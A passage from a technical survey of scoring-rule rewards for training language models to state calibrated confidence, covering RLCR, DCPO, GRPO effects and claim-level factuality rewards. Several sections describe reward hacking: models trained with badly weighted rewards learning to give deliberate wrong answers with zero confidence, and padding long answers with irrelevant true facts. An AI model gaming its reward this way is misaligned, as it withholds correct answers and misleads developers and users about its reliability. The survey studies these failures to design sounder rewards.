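which is −0.12 at $p=0.3$. The deliberate error still earns 0, so it wins. With a weight of $k$, deliberate errors win whenever $p$ is below $1-1/k$, which is 0.5 for a weight of 2 and 0.75 for a weight of 4. With a weight of 1 or less, they never win.

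Adding 1 for correctness to the logarithmic score fails in a similar way. At $p=0.3$, the best expected score for an honest answer is about −0.31, which is lower than the score for a deliberate error. Tan and colleagues calculate that deliberate errors score higher whenever $p$ is below about 0.648. A larger bonus lowers this threshold but doesn't eliminate it. With a bonus of 5, deliberate errors still score higher when the model has less than about a 1.8% chance of being right.

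These failures can be hard to notice because they affect only some questions. The model keeps answering the easy ones, and its overall accuracy may rise during training even as it stops answering the hard ones.

### When honesty and effort both pay

Damani and colleagues prove a general result for rewards of the form $\lambda o-L(c,o)$, where $\lambda$ is the bonus for a right answer and $L$ is a penalty. They show that an honest confidence is the best report for every answer exactly when $L$ is proper. Among honest reports, the answer with the highest chance of being right is then always the best choice if and only if

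$$L(p,1)-L(p,0)\le\lambda\quad\text{for every }p.$$

The left side is the extra penalty for being right rather than wrong at confidence $p$. The bonus has to outweigh this penalty, which is large at low confidence because a right answer is then unexpected. For the Brier score, the extra penalty is $(1-p)^2-p^2=1-2p$, which is never more than 1, so a bonus of 1 is enough. The same bonus works for the spherical score. For the logarithmic score, the extra penalty is $\ln\big((1-p)/p\big)$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0, so no bonus is large enough.

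In this theorem the bonus is the same at every confidence. Tan and colleagues allow any pair of smooth functions, with $f(c)$ as the reward for a right answer and $g(c)$ as the reward for a wrong one. They call the pair "non-hackable" if honest confidence is a best report, more confidence never lowers the reward for a right answer or raises it for a wrong one, and the honest optimum never falls as the chance of being right rises. This holds exactly when the pair meets three conditions:

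$$\frac{f'(c)}{c-1}=\frac{g'(c)}{c}=h(c),\qquad h(c)\le 0,\qquad f(0^+)\ge g(0^+).$$

At the honest report, $c=p$, the equation gives $p\,f'(p)+(1-p)\,g'(p)=0$, so reporting a slightly higher number gains as much on right answers as it loses on wrong ones. The condition on $h$ ensures that the honest report maximizes the expected score. If $h$ is strictly negative, no other report scores as well.

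The final condition compares the two rewards at the lowest confidence, just above 0, written $0^+$. The honest optimum has slope $f(p)-g(p)$. Because $f$ never falls and $g$ never rises as $p$ increases, this slope is smallest at the lowest confidence, so checking there is enough.

| Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Right minus wrong, near confidence 0 | Safe from deliberate errors |
|---|---|---|---|
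| $1$ | $0$ | 1 | Yes, but any confidence earns the same |
| $1-(1-c)^2$ | $-c^2$ | 0 | Yes |
| $1-2(1-c)^2$ | $-2c^2$ | −1 | No |
| $1+\ln c$ | $\ln(1-c)$ | $-\infty$ | No |
| $c$ | $c+\ln(1-c)$ | 0 | Yes |

The last row shows that a reward can be safe even if it penalizes confident errors without limit. The problem with the logarithmic score is its unlimited penalty for correct answers given with very low confidence, which makes it risky to try a hard question.

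Developers can keep the logarithmic score by restricting the numbers a model may state. Tan and colleagues multiply the score by $1/\ln 202$, about 0.19, and add 1 for a right answer. That reward meets the conditions for all confidences above 1/203, or about 0.5%, so they suggest raising lower numbers to that value. If the model can write only certain values, such as whole percentages, then under mild extra assumptions its best report is the nearest permitted value either above or below the true chance.

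### Scoring rules as averages over thresholds

Proper scoring rules are closely related to the error penalties of Kalai and colleagues, which give 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and $-t/(1-t)$ for a wrong one. Under those penalties, someone has to choose the threshold $t$. Suppose instead that the model states a confidence $c$, and the grader treats it as answering at every threshold below $c$ and abstaining at every threshold above. The grader then adds up the results over all thresholds, with a weight $w(t)$ for each:

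$$f(c)=\int_0^c w(t)\,dt,\qquad g(c)=-\int_0^c w(t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt .$$

The expected reward is

$$\int_0^c w(t)\,\frac{p-t}{1-t}\,dt .$$

The integrand is positive for thresholds below $p$ and negative for thresholds above it. Stating less than $p$ leaves out positive contributions, and stating more adds negative ones, so $c=p$ is the only best report if every weight is positive. Deliberate errors never score higher either, because an honest report adds up only positive amounts and a confidence of 0 scores zero.

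Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, averaged over thresholds in this way after their model failed to follow the thresholds stated in its prompts. They rescaled the penalties so that a right answer always earns 1, a wrong answer −1 and abstaining $2t-1$. Averaging evenly over thresholds then gives $2co-c^2$, which is the reward of Damani and colleagues, correctness minus the Brier score. On the original scale, this corresponds to the weight $w(t)=2(1-t)$. Tan and colleagues prove that every non-hackable reward is a threshold average of this sort plus one constant for right answers and another, no larger, for wrong answers.

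The weights determine which mistakes cost most. Overstating a chance of $p$ as $c$ loses

$$\int_p^c w(t)\,\frac{t-p}{1-t}\,dt,$$

so only the thresholds between the true chance and the stated one matter. A developer who expects people to act on answers only above 90% can put more weight there. Wu and colleagues also tried weights that emphasise thresholds near 0 and near 1, which produce a logarithmic reward with its extremes cut off. In the table, the cut-offs are at 0.01 and 0.99:

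| Weighting | Wrong at 50% | Wrong at 90% | Wrong at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness plus Brier, $w(t)=2(1-t)$ | −0.25 | −0.81 | −0.98 |
| Equal weights on the original penalties, $w(t)=1$ | −0.19 | −1.40 | −3.62 |
| Logarithmic with cut-offs | −0.15 | −0.50 | −1.00 |

All three versions give about 1 point for a right answer stated at 99%. If the answer is wrong, raising the stated confidence from 90% to 99% adds little to the penalty under the Brier version, doubles it under the logarithmic version, and more than doubles it under equal weights.

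### When the options are fixed

Some systems choose from a fixed list instead of writing text. For instance, a model that routes customer messages may give each department a probability. The developer can score these probabilities without asking the model to write a number.

If the records show the right option, the simplest method is to train the model with the Brier or logarithmic score as an ordinary loss. Often, though, the records show only whether the chosen option was right. For example, if a message is sent to the wrong department and comes back, the record shows that the choice was wrong but not which department was right.

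There is a reward for that situation. The model samples option $a$ with its own probability $\pi_a$, and the reward is $o_a-\pi_a$: correctness minus the probability of the sampled option. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, who credit Anthony Maio's open model eve-rlcd, give a short derivation. A policy-gradient algorithm makes each sampled option more likely in proportion to its reward, so the average update is

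$$\sum_a \pi_a\,(o_a-\pi_a)\,\nabla\ln\pi_a=\sum_a(o_a-\pi_a)\,\nabla\pi_a=-\tfrac12\,\nabla\sum_a(\pi_a-o_a)^2 .$$

This is −1/2 times the gradient of the Brier score for the whole list, so the updates reduce that score even though the model receives only one outcome at a time.

Suppose the library question comes with a list of eight years, and 1931 has a 0.3 chance of being right. If the model gives 1931 a probability of 0.76, the average reward for that option is $0.3-0.76=-0.46$, and its probability falls. At 0.3, the average reward is zero. Without subtracting the model's probability, this would be an ordinary correctness reward, which pushes the probability of 1931 towards 1.

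The method works only because the algorithm treats each reward as a fixed number, even though the reward depends on the model's own probability. The average reward is $\sum_a\pi_a(q_a-\pi_a)$, where $\pi_a$ is the probability the model gives option $a$ and $q_a$ is the chance that $a$ is right. If 1931 has a 0.3 chance of being right and the other seven years have a 0.1 chance each, this average is highest when the model gives 1931 a probability of about 0.21. A developer who maximised the average directly would therefore make the model underconfident.

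The same algorithm fails if its reward is the Brier score of the sampled option, written as $1-(o_a-\pi_a)^2$. Yuan (2026), in *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback*, shows that a wrong option then always earns at least as much as the right one. If 1931 is right and has a probability of 0.3, sampling it earns 0.51, while sampling a wrong year with a probability of 0.1 earns 0.99. With two options the rewards are always equal, so the model learns nothing. The cause is similar to that of deliberate errors, because the model earns the most for choosing something it rightly considers unlikely. In one of Yuan's runs, this reward cut accuracy on one type of question from 64% to 11%.

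When the right option is known, Antunes and colleagues recommend the direct loss, which has the same optimum without the random variation from sampling.

### What propriety does not provide

A proper rule rewards a model for stating the probability that the grader will accept its answer, which equals the probability of being right only if the grader is reliable. Suppose raters replace the answer key in the library example, accept every right date and notice only 20% of the wrong ones. They accept 1931 with probability $0.3+0.7\times0.8=0.86$, so the model gets its best expected score by stating 86%, even though the date has only a 30% chance of being right.

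A proper scoring rule rewards a model for using the information it has, but it also cannot supply information missing from the model's parameters and prompt. Suppose half the questions in a set have a 0.1 chance of a right answer and half have a 0.5 chance. A model that cannot distinguish the two groups should state 0.3 every time, and its expected correctness-plus-Brier reward is 0.09 per question. A model that can distinguish them should state 0.1 for one group and 0.5 for the other, which averages $(0.01+0.25)/2=0.13$. Both models are perfectly calibrated. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) notes that a higher score can come from better calibration, better separation of easy and hard cases, or both.

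Strictly proper rules all agree on the best report only if the model can state any probability exactly. Suppose a model's stated confidence always lands 0.2 above or 0.2 below the number it aims for, with equal probability, and its answer has a 0.7 chance of being right. Under the Brier score, it should still aim for 0.7, because overshooting and undershooting reduce the expected reward equally. Under the rule with equal weights on all thresholds, overshooting 0.7 reduces the expected reward nearly three times as much as undershooting it, so the best aim is 0.6 and the model would be underconfident on average, even though the rule is strictly proper. Tan and colleagues constructed families of safe rewards that lean towards overconfidence or underconfidence, and the models they trained mostly leaned the same way.

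The rule also scores each response separately. A model might state 60% for 1931 in one response and 70% for 1934 in another, though at most one date can be right. This cannot happen at the optimum, but Damani and colleagues still found high confidence in contradictory answers after training.

A proper scoring rule also does not guarantee that training will reach the optimum. In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) observe that reinforcement learning could in principle produce calibrated forecasters, because the true probability minimises the expected Brier score, but that in practice it degrades calibration. How the gradient is computed can matter too. In the *StartLux-Decision* experiments, exact differentiation improved calibration, but estimating the gradient by sampling answers did not.

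The division by the standard deviation in GRPO is known to distort stated confidence. Suppose a group of responses all name 1931, with confidences scattered closely around 0.3. Under the Brier score, one extra percentage point of confidence gains about 0.014 if 1931 is right and loses about 0.006 if it is wrong. Being wrong is more than twice as common, so over many such questions the gains and losses cancel and the confidence stays at 0.3. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two adjustments equally large, so the more common outcome determines the direction and the confidence drifts towards 0. A confidence of 0.7 likewise drifts towards 1. Yuan credits Michael Bereket and Jure Leskovec with showing in 2025 that this division drives forecasts to the extremes, while subtracting an unbiased group average leaves them calibrated. Damani and colleagues removed the division from their training,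 and Tan and colleagues did not use it either.

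## What happened when models were trained on scoring rules

Damani and colleagues trained models with the reward described in the previous section, which subtracts the Brier score from correctness. They call this method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. Their main experiment started from Qwen2.5-7B, a small pretrained open model.

### Questions with missing evidence

The training questions came from HotpotQA, where each answer depends on facts from two paragraphs. Each of the 20,000 questions came with eight paragraphs. The researchers removed both relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and one from another third, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. The model reasoned in writing, gave a short answer, discussed what might be wrong with it and stated a confidence between 0 and 1. A program checked whether the answer matched the key exactly.

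The researchers compared RLCR with an ordinary correctness reward and trained a second 7B model as a classifier to predict whether the correctness-trained model's answers were right. The HotpotQA test questions came with both relevant paragraphs. Six unfamiliar datasets covered trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Unfamiliar data accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
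|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The correctness-trained model had an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, exactly the figures for a model that is right 63% of the time and always states 100% confidence. Nearly all its stated confidences were above 0.9. RLCR's confidences covered the whole range, and accuracy fell by less than a point. RLCR also did slightly better than the classifier, which requires running a second large model.

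The average over the unfamiliar datasets hides large differences. On TriviaQA, the RLCR model got 60.8% of the questions right and had an ECE of 0.06. On SimpleQA, whose obscure facts are most like the library date, it got 12.1% right and had an ECE of 0.34. ECE is at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so average confidence was between 55% and 67% on TriviaQA and at most 46% on SimpleQA. If the model was overconfident throughout SimpleQA, its average confidence was only about 10 to 20 points lower there than on TriviaQA, while its accuracy was 49 points lower.

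A second experiment used 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. RLCR got 72.7% of the test problems right, compared with 72.9% for the correctness reward, and cut ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. The separate classifier had the same ECE and a better AUROC, 0.78 against 0.67. RLCR matched that AUROC when the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 500 detailed critiques of its solutions. But on unfamiliar questions, the fine-tuned model often worked out the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field, which lowered accuracy from 50.9% to 43.8%. A one-line warning in the prompt raised it to 49.8%.

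Damani and colleagues also checked whether the model's confidences were consistent. They sampled several responses to a question, averaged the confidence given to each distinct answer, and added up the averages. If only one answer can be right, the total should not exceed 1. On HotpotQA the totals were close to 1. On unfamiliar data they were often higher, because the model gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. The correctness-trained model did this more.

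### Training only the confidence

In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct only on how it stated its confidence, not on its answers. The model first answered a TriviaQA question, then gave its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. The reward was the logarithmic score, with probabilities of exactly 0 and 1 moved slightly inwards to keep the penalty finite. Because the reward had no influence on which answer the model gave, training did not encourage deliberate errors.

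Before training, the model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.346 and an AUROC of 0.586. Agreement among sampled answers did much better, with an ECE of 0.113 and an AUROC of 0.821, but it requires sampling several answers to every question. Bani-Harouni and colleagues report that their training substantially improved calibration and that the improvement carried over to tasks the model had not trained on.

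Damani and colleagues tried a similar approach with the Brier score. They took the correctness-trained model and applied the calibration reward only to its discussion of uncertainty and its stated confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE fell to 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53. The model had learned roughly how often it was right, but its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The researchers suspect that the correctness-trained model was a poor starting point because its outputs had become less varied.

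### When a model rarely writes a low number

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses per question from three open models on a set of mathematics questions. Fewer than 5% of the responses included a stated confidence below 0.5, and confidence was high for wrong answers too.

This matters because reinforcement learning can reward only what the model writes. If the model states confidence $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the gradient for that choice is

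$$\pi_i\,(u_i-\bar u),$$

where $u_i$ is the expected reward for stating $c_i$ and $\bar u$ is the average over all the confidences the model might state. Suppose the model writes "30%" once in a thousand responses. Even if 30% would score far better than its usual 95%, the factor of 0.001 keeps the update tiny. Che and colleagues found the same effect in models that had almost stopped answering.

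When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder mathematics test than on an easier one, while average confidence was only 9.7% lower. But when Ma and colleagues ran RLCR on the same model, the AUROC of its stated confidence rose from 0.61 to 0.75.

To remedy this, the researchers propose a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each response gets a target confidence halfway between the share of right answers and its own correctness (1 or 0). If 15 of 50 responses about the library are right, the target is 0.65 for the right ones and 0.15 for the wrong ones, so the average target is still 0.3. The researchers then choose equal numbers of examples for each target, so that the training covers low, middling and high confidences. They train the model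 on a response's reasoning only when its answer is right. Across 16 benchmarks, this stage improved calibration for five reinforcement learning methods and made confidence better at separating right from wrong answers, with similar accuracy.

### Stated thresholds, stated confidence and the critic

Wu and colleagues compared three ways of getting a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to act on its uncertainty, training on about 17,000 mathematics problems.

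Wu and colleagues began by putting a random threshold $t$ in each prompt and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for an error. This failed. The model abstained about as often at low thresholds as at high ones, and it declined some problems even at $t=0$, where a wrong answer carries no penalty. They attribute the failure to a noisy training signal, since each response gives feedback about only one threshold and the penalty ranges from zero to arbitrarily large. In later work, He and colleagues traced it to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards.

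Asking for a stated confidence removes the need for a random threshold, since the reward averages over all thresholds at once.

The third source of confidence is the critic, a second network that the PPO algorithm trains to predict the reward a response will receive. Training minimises the squared error of these predictions, which amounts to the Brier score when the reward depends only on correctness. The critic's prediction at the end of a response therefore estimates the chance that the answer is right.

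The table gives results on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems. The calibration error is a smoothed version of ECE that does not depend on how one groups the answers.

| Training reward and source of confidence | Accuracy | Smoothed ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, stated confidence | 29.1% | 0.632 | 0.715 |
| Correctness, stated confidence | 36.1% | 0.560 | 0.786 |
| Correctness minus Brier, stated confidence | 39.5% | 0.177 | 0.902 |
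| Logarithmic with cut-offs, stated confidence | 36.4% | 0.174 | 0.854 |
| Correctness, critic's prediction | 38.7% | 0.061 | 0.881 |

GPT-5, a leading model in 2025, solved 68.0% of the problems, but its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.706. The small model was much worse at mathematics but better at recognising its mistakes. The accuracy differences among the trained versions are less informative, because two versions trained with a correctness reward differ by 2.6 points. The apparent gain from adding the Brier term may therefore be chance.

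Wu and colleagues then tested the models on SimpleQA without further training. The version trained on correctness minus Brier got 5.8% of the questions right. Its AUROC was 0.704, up from 0.561 before training, and its smoothed ECE fell from 0.821 to 0.459. The critic's AUROC was slightly higher, at 0.734, but its calibration error was 0.665.

The model had carried over some ability to rank its answers, but its confidences were still far too high. A calibration error of 0.459 at 5.8% accuracy implies an average confidence of roughly 50%. Wu and colleagues note that Gemini 2.5 Pro had a similar error, 0.451, but that model was right 54.5% of the time. A model trained this way might rank the library date below facts it knows well and still state a confidence in it that is many times too high.

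### Does calibration cost accuracy?

Damani and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy, but Ma and colleagues argue that accuracy and calibration conflict when a model is overconfident. Their proof attaches a confidence $\phi(y)$ to each response $y$ and defines the model's confidence on a question $x$ as the average

$$C=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\phi(y).$$

They assume that right responses tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. To become more accurate, the model must shift probability towards right responses, which raises $C$. To become better calibrated, an overconfident model must lower $C$, which shifts probability away from confident responses, including many right ones. The two gradients therefore point in partly opposite directions.

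The proof holds the model's accuracy fixed while its confidence varies, but RLCR's reward scores the outcome of each response. Suppose a model states 0.9 for every answer. The Brier penalty is 0.01 for a right answer and 0.81 for a wrong one, so a right answer gets 1.8 points more than a wrong one, compared with 1 point more if only correctness were rewarded. The calibration term therefore strengthens this overconfident model's incentive to be right. In general, the difference is $2c$ at a stated confidence of $c$, so the calibration term weakens the incentive only when confidence is below 0.5.

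A more convincing explanation for a loss is that RLCR applies a single reward to the whole response. Two correct solutions with confidences of 0.9 and 0.5 receive rewards of 0.99 and 0.75, so training favours the reasoning in the first. If every response in a group is right, a correctness reward does not change the reasoning, while RLCR keeps adjusting it according to the confidence stated after it. Dividing by the standard deviation would magnify even small differences between these rewards. Damani and colleagues removed that division, but Ma and colleagues' formula keeps it.

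Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimisation), uses a correctness reward to update the reasoning and answer, and a separate calibration reward to update the confidence. On five mathematics benchmarks with Qwen3-8B, DCPO averaged 60.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.128, while RLCR averaged 56.5% with an ECE of 0.139. When they removed the separation, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258. This comparison is better evidence for separating the rewards than the proof is.

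The correctness-trained model averaged 60.4% accuracy when it only had to answer, 3.9 points higher than the RLCR model. When it also had to state a confidence, as the RLCR model did, it averaged 57.4%, and the gap was 0.9 points. On the 2024 AIME, accuracy fell from 40.0% to 32.8% with RLCR, but that competition has only 30 problems, so the difference is about two problems.

Other studies have since run the same comparison. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained three models on mathematics, including a version of Llama that had already been trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA.

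| Study and model | Test | Correctness reward | Correctness minus Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | HotpotQA | 62.7% | 61.8% |
| Tan and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B | HotpotQA | 65.7% | 65.0% |
| Wu and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | BeyondAIME | 36.1% | 39.5% |
| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Five mathematics benchmarks | 57.4% | 56.5% |
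| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 32.0% | 26.7% |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen2.5-7B | Six mathematics benchmarks | 56.9% | 54.8% |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen3-8B | Six mathematics benchmarks | 66.6% | 66.0% |
| Lee and Lee, Llama-8B | Six mathematics benchmarks | 59.5% | 52.1% |

Accuracy usually falls by about a point or two, with much larger losses in programming and for the Llama model. On unfamiliar data, however, the Llama model was 1.7 points more accurate than its correctness-trained counterpart. Long solutions may lose more accuracy because the shared reward disturbs more text. The number of responses per question may also matter, since an average over fewer responses is noisier. Damani and colleagues generated 32 responses per question, while Ma and colleagues generated eight. No study has varied these settings one at a time.

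DCPO's calibration reward is not a proper score, as Tan and colleagues point out. It is the negative of the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target that combines the response's own correctness with the share of correct responses in the group. This works reasonably well for mathematics problems, where eight attempts often produce different answers and the share falls between 0 and 1. But if all eight responses name 1931, the target is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a 0.3 chance of being right, the model then gets the highest expected reward by stating a confidence of 0 rather than 0.3.

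### Models that learned to be wrong

The theory predicts that a badly weighted reward will teach a model to give wrong answers with zero confidence, and Tan and colleagues observed this in training. They trained with several rewards on HotpotQA questions, both complete and with two paragraphs removed at random. The table classes the incomplete questions as "easy", "medium" or "hard" according to how much relevant evidence remained.

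| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard | Complete questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 65.7% |
| Correctness minus Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 65.0% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 65.1% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 64.7% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Doubling the Brier term cut accuracy by about a sixth on the easy questions and by more than half on the hard ones. This is roughly the expected pattern, because the reward favours deliberate errors when the chance of being right is below 0.5. The logarithmic reward, for which that threshold is about 0.65, reduced accuracy more. Neither reward reduced accuracy much on complete questions, where the model was right about 65% of the time.

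On DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, both rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero, even on the easy problems that a correctness-trained model solved 53% of the time. The model may have stopped attempting problems before it learned to tell easy ones from hard ones. On another mathematics dataset, the doubled Brier term did almost no harm, even on hard problems, where accuracy was about 32%.

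Damani and colleagues also got mixed results with the logarithmic reward. In a toy task, models saw up to five random draws from a set of five options and had to predict the next one. The model trained with the logarithmic reward soon gave an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time, while the one trained with the Brier term got 34.4% right. On HotpotQA, the logarithmic version reached 59.5% accuracy and showed no sign of deliberate errors, so models do not always discover during training that they have an incentive to fail.

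In Tan and colleagues' runs, some of the deliberate errors were responses such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which a user would usually prefer to a false date. But the weights in the reward had set a threshold for answering that nobody chose, and the model withheld answers that had a fair chance of being right.

### Changing what the model reports

RL-ARC is one of several later methods that change what the model has to report. The model states one confidence for its reasoning, $c_r$, and another for its answer, $c_a$. Its reward is RLCR's minus an extra penalty proportional to $(c_a-c_r)^2$ when the answer is right and to $c_r^2$ when the answer is wrong. In Lee and Lee's tests on unfamiliar data, ECE was lower with RL-ARC than with RLCR, at 0.16 versus 0.20 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.17 versus 0.22 for Qwen3-8B.

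The extra penalty makes the reward favour underconfidence. If both versions of the penalty have a weight of 1, the best reasoning confidence is $p\,c_a$, where $p$ is the chance of being right. Substituting this into the reward gives a best answer confidence of

$$c_a=\frac{p}{1+p(1-p)},$$

which is about 0.25 for $p=0.3$ and 0.58 for $p=0.7$. Smaller weights bring it closer to $p$. Some of the improvement on unfamiliar data may therefore come from lowering confidence generally, which helps when a model is overconfident.

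*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) drops the stated confidence number. It rewards right responses for agreeing with the other responses to the same question, and wrong ones for disagreeing. Users can then estimate the model's confidence by sampling several answers and checking how much they agree. If the model is unsure about the library, it should give different years on different attempts, but a user who sees only one answer can't tell that it is unsure.

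A model can also list several possible answers with a confidence for each, such as "1931, 30%; 1934, 10%; 1929, 10%". *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to do this with three answers. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average Brier score. When only one answer can be right, a formatting rule also requires the confidences to add up to no more than 1, so the model can't give high confidence to two conflicting answers.

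On a medical dataset where several diagnoses can fit the same symptoms, each list contained 0.77 right answers on average. Three separate responses from a model trained with ordinary RLCR together contained 0.65 and used more than twice as many tokens. Confidence in the first answer listed was very well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.01, but that answer was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model.

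The method did worse on HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs. Fewer than 30% of the lists contained the right answer, yet the model tended to make its three confidences add up to 100%. In the library question, this tendency would turn 30%, 10% and 10% into 60%, 20% and 20%. The ECE for the first answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for ordinary RLCR. Puri and colleagues found that the model did not try enough lower totals during training to correct the tendency.

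### The number and the words around it

The models trained in these experiments have 3 to 8 billion parameters, except one or two that are slightly smaller, and nearly all the answers are short enough for a program or another model to check. The results show that scoring rules can work at this scale, but not how much a much larger model would gain or whether it would be better at exploiting a flawed reward.

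It is also unclear how closely the stated number is connected to the text. Damani and colleagues tested this by telling the RLCR model to skip its discussion of uncertainty. Its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09, still far below the correctness-trained model's 0.37. Asking the correctness-trained model to discuss its uncertainty lowered its ECE only to 0.34. The discussion helps calibration, but most of the improvement comes from the reward.

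The researchers also trained classifiers to predict correctness from the model's text with the stated confidence deleted. Small classifiers did better with text that included a discussion of uncertainty than with text from the correctness-trained model. A 7B classifier did about equally well with either, which suggests that a capable classifier can find most of the same information in the solution itself. When the model wrote a new discussion of the same solution, its stated confidence usually changed little. In the mathematics experiment, the discussions were often generic and did not refer to particular steps.

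None of these rewards depends on whether an answer's wording matches the model's reported confidence. A model may report its doubt accurately in a separate field but word the answer as a bare assertion, which is all users see if a chatbot shows only the answer.

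## Scoring the claims inside a long answer

Most of the rewards described so far apply to a single answer that is either right or wrong. If a user asks for a paragraph about the town library, the model may name the architect, give the opening year and add that the building "played an important part in local life". These claims are not equally likely to be right, so a single confidence for the paragraph is little help in deciding what to check. The last claim is too vague to check. Other claims depend on each other. If the model names the wrong architect, it will probably also be wrong about where the architect trained. The model can also improve its score by choosing to make safer claims.

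### Splitting, searching and labelling

Developers usually start with the kind of automated fact-checking that Tian and colleagues used to rank biographies. A program splits the answer into short claims, looks up evidence for each one and labels the claim as supported or not. For reinforcement learning, a formula then combines the labels into a number. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) used VeriScore, which extracts only claims it can verify and searches Google for evidence. The original program takes about two minutes per answer, but they ran its steps in parallel and cut this to under five seconds, fast enough for reinforcement learning.

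How the checker splits the text into claims affects the score. If a sentence gives the library's town, county and country, the checker may count three supported claims, which reduce the effect of a wrong opening year.

### Saying less and saying more

Suppose the model could make five claims about the library, with chances of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 of being right. The last is the opening year. The model starts with the safest claim and adds the others in order. Write $T$ for the number of claims it makes and $F$ for the number the checker supports. If the checker makes no mistakes and the claims are independent, the expected scores under five possible rewards are:

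| Claims made | $F/T$ | $F/(T+1)$ | $F-0.6\,T$ | $2F/(T+5)$ | 1 if all are right, else 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.12 |

The first reward, precision, is highest when the model states only its safest fact. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues add 1 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but this also rewards slightly longer answers.

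The third reward, from *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026), subtracts 0.6 points for every claim and adds 1 for each correct one, so a claim raises the expected score only if its chance of being right is above 0.6. This applies the error penalty for short answers to each claim, with a threshold of 0.6. If the deduction were 1, any uncertain claim would lower the expected score, and the model would do best to say nothing. Liu and Wang found that a deduction of 1 made their model too conservative.

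The fourth is VeriScore's own summary score, F1. It combines precision with coverage, which is $F$ divided by the number of correct claims a good answer should contain (here five). Adding a claim raises F1 if the claim's chance of being right is more than half the current score. With four claims the threshold is 0.36, so a claim can raise F1 even when it is much too risky to raise Liu and Wang's reward. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues also object that the number of claims expected of a good answer is close to arbitrary.

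Rewards for coverage can be exploited too, because true claims need not be relevant. Under the third reward, a model could add that Paris is the capital of France and gain 0.4 points. In an early experiment by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, a model asked about Leon Wildes replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. They therefore proposed a reward with three parts:

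$$\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\,\mathbb{1}\{y\succ y_{\text{ref}}\}.$$

The second part rewards detail. The third is 1 if a language model prefers the answer $y$ to a reference answer $y_{\text{ref}}$ from the untrained model. This is again a preference reward, so it can favor answers that merely look good, but its weight here is small.

Another way to measure coverage is to decide in advance what an answer should contain. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) prepares a checklist of facts for each question before training. It still adds a preference reward for readability and a penalty for excessive length.

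### Results of training on claim checks

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several versions of their reward. The table gives averages over six sets of questions that call for long answers. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
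| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail ($\lambda=0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
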